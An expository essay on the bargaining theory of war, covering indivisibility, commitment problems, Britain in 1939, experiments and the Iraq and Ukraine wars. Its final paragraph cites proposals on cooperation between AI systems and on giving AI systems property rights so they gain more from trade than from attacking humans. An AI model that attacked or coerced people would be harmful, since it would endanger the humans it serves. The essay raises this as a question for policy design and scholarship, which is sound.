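Stacie Goddard, in *Uncommon Ground* (2006), attributes indivisibility to the arguments leaders use to justify their claims. Leaders pick arguments that will win them support, but some of these make it impossible for them to recognize the other side's claim as legitimate, so the two sides bring irreconcilable demands to negotiations. She argues that Ulster became indivisible during the struggle for support over Irish self-rule, and that this was not inevitable. Richard Sosis is more hopeful about compromise, and in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* he draws on research into religious thinking to argue that land is easier to divide than a particular sacred site.

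Goddard and Hassner disagree with Fearon less than it may seem, since he too blamed politics for most failures to compromise.

Powell argued that even an indivisible prize does not explain a war, because the two sides could hold a lottery for it with the same odds as the war. Suppose two states both want an island worth $100 that cannot be shared. If each has an even chance of winning a war and fighting costs each side $20, war is worth $30 to each on average, while tossing a coin for the island is worth $50.

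After the toss, the loser has nothing but could still expect $30 from a war. If the prize were divisible, the winner could hand over $30 worth of it to keep the peace, but this island cannot be divided. Powell compared the coin toss to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit but is worth little if the loser can go to court anyway. He concluded that indivisibility is a commitment problem and that there are only two rationalist explanations for war.

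The work on indivisible territory is still relevant. If two sides cannot split a city, they lose the compromises that each might have kept voluntarily and are left with arrangements that somebody would have to enforce. Powell's argument also assumes that people care only about who ends up with the prize. Believers who would fight for a holy place might still be appalled by a coin toss for it, even if the toss gave them the same chance of winning it as a war would.

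### Long wars, and Britain in 1939

Powell thought that scholars had relied too heavily on private information, partly because some wars last for years. If two sides fight because they misjudge each other, they should soon learn better by fighting. He noted that the 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and that only 13 lasted three years or more. Civil wars are much longer. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell quoted a 2004 study in which Fearon observed that after a few years both sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's abilities and resolve. These figures are a serious problem for informational accounts of civil war, but less so for those of wars between states, most of which end fairly soon.

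The few interstate wars in which intense fighting goes on for years do most of the damage. Alex Weisiger studied these wars in *Logics of War* (2013), using two centuries of statistics and nine case studies. He attributes the Paraguayan War, the Second World War and the Crimean, Pacific and Iran–Iraq wars to commitment problems, and the short Persian Gulf War to optimism. He finds that in the longest and deadliest wars, one side sincerely demands unconditional surrender. A commitment problem would explain this demand, since a state that doesn't trust its enemy's promises will want to leave that enemy unable to break them.

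Powell's other reason was Britain's decision to fight Germany in 1939. In the standard models of private information, a state content with the status quo would always rather appease an opponent than fight it, however much it had to concede, if it knew what the opponent would accept. The state would only have to give the opponent as much as the opponent expected to get from war, and would keep everything saved by avoiding war. War happens in these models because the state doesn't know how much is needed and offers too little.

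British policy in the 1930s fits this account at first. Britain and France were unsure what Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions. But Britain went to war after learning more about its opponent. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British government became increasingly sure that it could not accept Hitler's demands. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

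But Hitler may have misjudged Britain. On August 25 he ordered the attack on Poland for the next day, then called it off within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. He told Hermann Göring that he wanted to see whether he could keep Britain out. On August 31, the day before the invasion, he still expected Britain and France to stay out.

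Powell conceded that Hitler would probably not have pressed Poland that spring if he had known that Britain would stand firm. He argued that this affected when the war came, but not whether it came. In 1937 Hitler had told his commanders that Germany must solve its "problem of space" by 1943–45, when its relative strength would peak. In the summer of 1940, after Britain had refused several times to negotiate, he attacked it. Even then, the German army's chief of staff recorded Hitler's belief that one more show of force would probably make Britain give in. Powell makes a good case that a war would have come eventually, but he cannot rule out that hopes of British surrender still influenced Hitler.

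The models of Fearon and Powell predict that a rising state will avoid war, since its position will improve if it waits. In *An Economic Theory of War* (2018), however, Monteiro and Debs count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war. Hitler's timetable is a partial answer in the German case, because he expected Germany's advantage to disappear after 1945 and so had the same reason to fight early as the leader of a declining state.

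### The cost of arming forever

Powell added a commitment problem that does not depend on a shift in power. Most models of war include the cost of fighting but leave out the cost of the weapons that prevent it. Suppose two states must together spend a quarter of their resources on arms every year to deter each other, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of those resources but let the winner disarm. The two states have 75 percent left to consume in peacetime, while the winner of a war would have 80 percent. If both states are patient, at least one will prefer to fight.

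President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States would have to be ready at any moment to inflict more damage on the Soviet Union than it could inflict in return. If the country had to bear the expense indefinitely, it "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government." He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, and was worried only about paying for it. The United States never started that war, so the letter is evidence that leaders can reason this way, but not that such reasoning has caused a war.

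## How well has the theory held up against real wars?

In *Where Is International Relations Going?* (2016), Jeff Colgan examined the required reading for doctoral students of international relations and found that American universities assign Fearon's article more often than any other journal article. Lake and Wan call the bargaining view of war a paradigm shift, similar in form to the Copernican revolution though much less important. Their evidence is that it has displaced the older view in widely used textbooks, but Lake co-wrote the textbook they cite and admits he was an early convert. Colgan's reading lists are better evidence of influence, although teachers also assign articles in order to argue with them.

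Stephen Walt, a prominent realist, called Fearon's account insightful and intelligent in 1999 but denied that it made a new theoretical claim. He thought it restated ideas that Robert Art, Robert Jervis and Kenneth Oye had already put forward. Lake and Wan also name Jervis as a forerunner. In 1978 Jervis had pointed out that a state arming for defense looks much like one arming for attack, so uncertainty about intentions can end in war.

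Fearon had conceded much of this in advance. He wrote that neither of his two mechanisms was entirely new, and that the study of war already had a long list of conjectures that somebody needed to take apart and reassemble into a coherent theory. Walt's complaint applies more to the mechanisms than to the article's criticism of the usual explanations for war.

### Can the theory predict a war?

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that if private information causes wars, there is a limit to how well anyone can predict them. A rational government adjusts its offers to everything it knows about its rival. If it knew that the rival was unusually stubborn, it would offer more, and there would be no war. Whether a crisis ends in war therefore depends on what the government did not know when it made its offer, which a scholar with the same information would not know either.

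Gartzke compared such a government to an archer who has allowed for the wind as well as he can. His aim is right on average, but conditions he could not foresee decide where each arrow lands. In Gartzke's view, whether a particular crisis becomes a war is likewise a matter of chance. He still thought scholars could identify which states might fight, since most pairs of states lack the means or the motive. But he thought they would do little better than chance at picking out the crises that end in war, and that studies of single wars were especially vulnerable to his argument.

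Fearon had anticipated a related objection. Anarchy and private information are always present in international politics, so how can they explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not? He accepted the point, but replied that scholars must understand a mechanism before they can find out what triggers it. In his model of preventive war, for instance, anarchy is constant, while the size of the shift in power and the cost of fighting vary from case to case.

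In the example where A demands part of $100 from a rival whose cost of fighting is private information, the chance of war falls as A's own cost of fighting rises. Gartzke wrote that A does best to make a demand that the average opponent would just accept, which makes war and peace equally likely. In this example, that is right only if war costs A nothing. We can therefore use the theory to judge that one crisis is more dangerous than another, even if we cannot use it to predict which of them will end in war.

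### Preventive war in the laboratory

Gartzke also doubted that commitment problems cause many wars, because it is unclear how fighting would make a rising state's promise of restraint believable. If the declining state attacks and cripples its rival, the attacker then has the growing advantage and cannot credibly promise restraint either. The war should then continue until one side is unable to fight, and most states would make concessions to avoid a war that destructive. If fighting would instead lead to terms both sides could accept, Gartzke thought well-informed states could agree on those terms without fighting.

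That last step is the weakest. A victorious army can destroy a rival's capacity to grow, which is more secure than an agreement the rival could later break. But Gartzke's expectation that such wars would be rare and intense fits Weisiger's later finding that commitment problems lay behind several of the longest and deadliest wars.

Researchers can remove private information in a laboratory and see whether people still fight. Dustin Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), had 72 students play Fearon's preventive-war model for money. In each pair, A proposed a division of one dollar and B accepted or rejected it. A rejection cost both players 20 cents and led to a lottery, whose winner took the whole dollar in that round and every later one. Both players knew the rules, including that B had a 70 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only a 30 percent chance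 from the second round on.

After each round, the computer determined at random whether the pair would play another. The chance of another round was 30 percent for half of the students and 70 percent for the other half. People usually cooperate more when they expect to meet again, but Fearon's model predicts less cooperation here, because B loses more from its coming weakness when the future is longer.

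| | 30% chance of another round | 70% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| What B can expect from fighting in the first round | $0.80 | $2.13 |
| The most B can expect if it accepts the first offer | $1.07 | $1.56 |
| First offers that B should reject | those below $0.73 | all |
| First offers that B did reject | 51% | 63% |

The results in the table come from the second run of the experiment, after the students had played every opponent once. The difference between the two groups is modest but in the predicted direction, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 8 percent of the time. The difference was clearer when A offered B at least half of the dollar. B rejected 45 percent of those offers in the shorter game and 61 percent in the longer one.

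The model was much less accurate about how often people would fight. It predicted that B would reject every offer in the longer game, but B accepted more than a third of them. In the shorter game, it predicted that A would offer 73 cents and B would accept. A offered only 63 cents on average, so many of B's rejections were sensible replies to offers that were too low. A's average offer had been 56 cents in the first run, which suggests that the students were learning.

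Tingley varied the length of the future and kept the shift in power the same. Kai Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested the commitment problem itself and found that it made conflict much more frequent. When power was about to shift, adding private information made no significant difference. Players who are about to lose power may already have reason enough to fight, so this result does not show that private information is harmless. Quek also examined Japan's decision-making on the eve of the Pacific War to see whether the experimental result was realistic.

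Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated preventive wars if the rising player's first offer was large enough. Fearon's model also predicts peace under both conditions.

In these experiments, people responded at least roughly to the incentives in the model. But the experiments cannot show how often governments face such incentives, or whether a cabinet deciding on war would behave like students who stand to earn about $20. Tingley acknowledged the second problem, but saw no clear reason to expect other people to behave in the opposite way.

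### Measuring what leaders expected

Preventive war depends on leaders' expectations, which are hard to recover from historical data. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts as a substitute for those expectations. As Fearon's model predicts, when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, another state became more likely to start a war against it. The result depends on how closely the forecasts match what leaders expected, since leaders may have feared growth that the forecasts missed or overlooked growth that the forecasts picked up.

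How much leaders care about the future is even harder to measure. Tingley describes an attempt by Bearce, Floros and McKibben to infer it from economic growth, the timing of elections and shared membership in international organizations, but he doubts that these indicators measure only concern for the future. A leader's attitude to preventive war can also change. Otto von Bismarck once said that no government that thought war inevitable would let its enemy choose the moment, but he later compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death."

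To test whether private information causes war, researchers need secrets that later came to light. In a 2016 study, Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used secret alliances, because a state with a hidden ally knows it is stronger than its rival believes. They found that the resulting optimism made conflict more likely. This supports hidden strength as a cause of war, for which Fearon had found little evidence in diplomatic records. However, states may also sign secret alliances because they already expect to fight.

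In *Empirically Assessing the Bargaining Theory of War* (2017), Gartzke and Paul Poast noted that there were still few empirical tests of the theory. They thought researchers should answer questions such as how much uncertainty it takes to make war possible and which kinds are most dangerous.

### The wars in Iraq and Ukraine

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a hard case for the theory. The United States was far stronger than Iraq, and Saddam Hussein stood to lose everything, so both sides had good reason to look for a deal.

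In "Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory" (2010), David Lake gave four reasons the standard bargaining model explains the Iraq War poorly. The model treats each state as a single actor, but domestic interests such as Exxon and Halliburton affected how the war went and how it might be resolved. The model has only two players, but Saddam was signaling to Iran and to the Kurds in Iraq as well as to the United States. It assumes that a settlement ends the war, but the Americans struggled to impose their will on an opponent they had already defeated. It also assumes that leaders are rational, but Lake found biased reasoning in both governments.

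Saddam's other audiences are the easiest of these to fit into Fearon's theory, because they gave him another reason to misrepresent his strength. The trouble after the victory makes the war harder to explain. If the Bush administration had foreseen it, war would have looked worse, and the administration would have preferred more of the possible settlements to fighting. It must have misjudged what would follow, which leads back to Lake's point about bias.

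Fearon set aside bias and domestic politics from the start. If they were the main causes of the Iraq War, his theory still holds for rational, unitary states, but it explains little about this war. Lake has still kept the bargaining approach. He and Wan point to newer research on what leaders and their advisers personally stand to gain or lose, which assumes that decision-makers are rational but not that states are unitary.

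Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro offered a different account of preventive war in 2014. Fearon treated the rising state's growth as given, but in their model the weaker state decides whether to invest in something that would make it much stronger, such as nuclear weapons. If its rival could see that decision, the weaker state would not invest, because it would know that investing would provoke an attack, and there would be no war. If it can invest in secret, it may try to finish the weapon before its rival finds out, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone.

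Suppose a preventive war would cost the stronger state $20 and would certainly stop any weapons program, while a finished weapon would cost that state $100 in later concessions. The state will attack if it thinks the chance that a program exists is more than one in five. If it attacks when the chance is only just above that level, nearly four in five of its attacks would be against states with no program. If the war cost only $10, a one-in-ten chance would be enough. This is why Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to target states that are not arming.

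Debs and Monteiro's account fits the outcome in Iraq, where the Americans found no active nuclear program. Matthew Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, also classes the invasion as a preventive war, aimed at stopping Saddam from acquiring nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro give commitment problems a smaller role than Fearon did and imperfect information a larger one, but their explanation needs both. The United States would have had no reason to attack if it had been certain that there was no program, and its suspicions would not have mattered if Saddam could have bound himself never to start one. Their explanation is weakest on inspections, which might have settled whether Iraq had a program. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and the United States invaded while they were asking for more time.

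Ahsan Butt doubts that the United States wanted a deal with Iraq. He argues that it fought to demonstrate its power after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that Iraq could not plausibly have offered any concession that would have prevented the war. In Fearon's model, this would mean that fighting itself brought the United States a benefit. Suppose everything in dispute was worth 1, and the United States had a 90 percent chance of winning it all by war. If war cost the United States 0.2 and the demonstration was worth 0.5, war would be worth 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.2 to it, more than the 1 it would get if Iraq surrendered everything. There would be no bargaining range, even though neither side was hiding anything or likely to break a promise.

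Fearon's result does not cover a state that values fighting for its own sake, and Butt's account of the Iraq War comes close to that exception. One reply is that a demonstration of force is useful only if other countries are unsure of American resolve, which is private information. Fearon had suggested a similar motive for Finland and the Chechens. But the United States wanted to impress states other than Iraq, so this reply needs more than the two players in Fearon's model, a limit Lake had complained about.

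Debs and Monteiro's account implies that there would have been no war if Iraq had proved beyond doubt that it had no weapons program, while Butt's implies that the United States would have invaded anyway. Iraq never managed to prove that it had no program, so the course of the war cannot show which account is right.

Scholars have also applied the theory to Russia's war in Ukraine. Scott Wolford, introducing a symposium on the war, sorts the contributors' explanations into "costly war" and "costly peace" mechanisms. In the second kind, peace is itself expensive to maintain, as it is for Powell's two states that have to arm forever. Wolford thinks the bargaining framework helps scholars identify possible causes of a particular war and rule some out. This aim is more modest than predicting wars and more compatible with Gartzke's argument.

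### Civil wars and AI systems

Scholars now study civil wars, insurgencies and terrorism in the same terms as wars between states, which Lake and Wan count as a success for the theory. Even Gartzke thought that commitment problems were a more prominent cause of civil wars, because the two sides find it harder to reach agreements that both can credibly promise to keep. Rebels who make peace often have to disarm and live under the government they fought, which leaves them little means of making it keep its word.

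Many civil wars start again after they end. Several scholars have used bargaining theory to study how to prevent this, and concluded that outright victory by one side works best. Victory shows who is stronger and should leave the loser unable to fight again, which would remove both of Fearon's causes of war. In *Bargaining Theory, Civil War Outcomes, and War Recurrence*, Caroline Hartzell reports that a growing number of tests cast doubt on this claim. She sees this as a sign that a theory of interstate war has limits when applied to civil wars. One likely difficulty is that the losers of a civil war usually go on living in the same country as the winners and may find new reasons and new means to fight. The Americans met a similar problem in Iraq, where defeating the army did not end resistance.

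Some writers on artificial intelligence have also borrowed from Fearon, especially his idea of commitment problems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and others, includes the ability to make credible commitments among the things AI systems would need in order to cooperate. One question in Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems is whether they could trust each other more if each could inspect the other's code. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make enforceable contracts, so that both they and humans would gain more from trade than from attacking each other. Their proposal depends on courts that both sides obey, which the states in Fearon's theory don't have.
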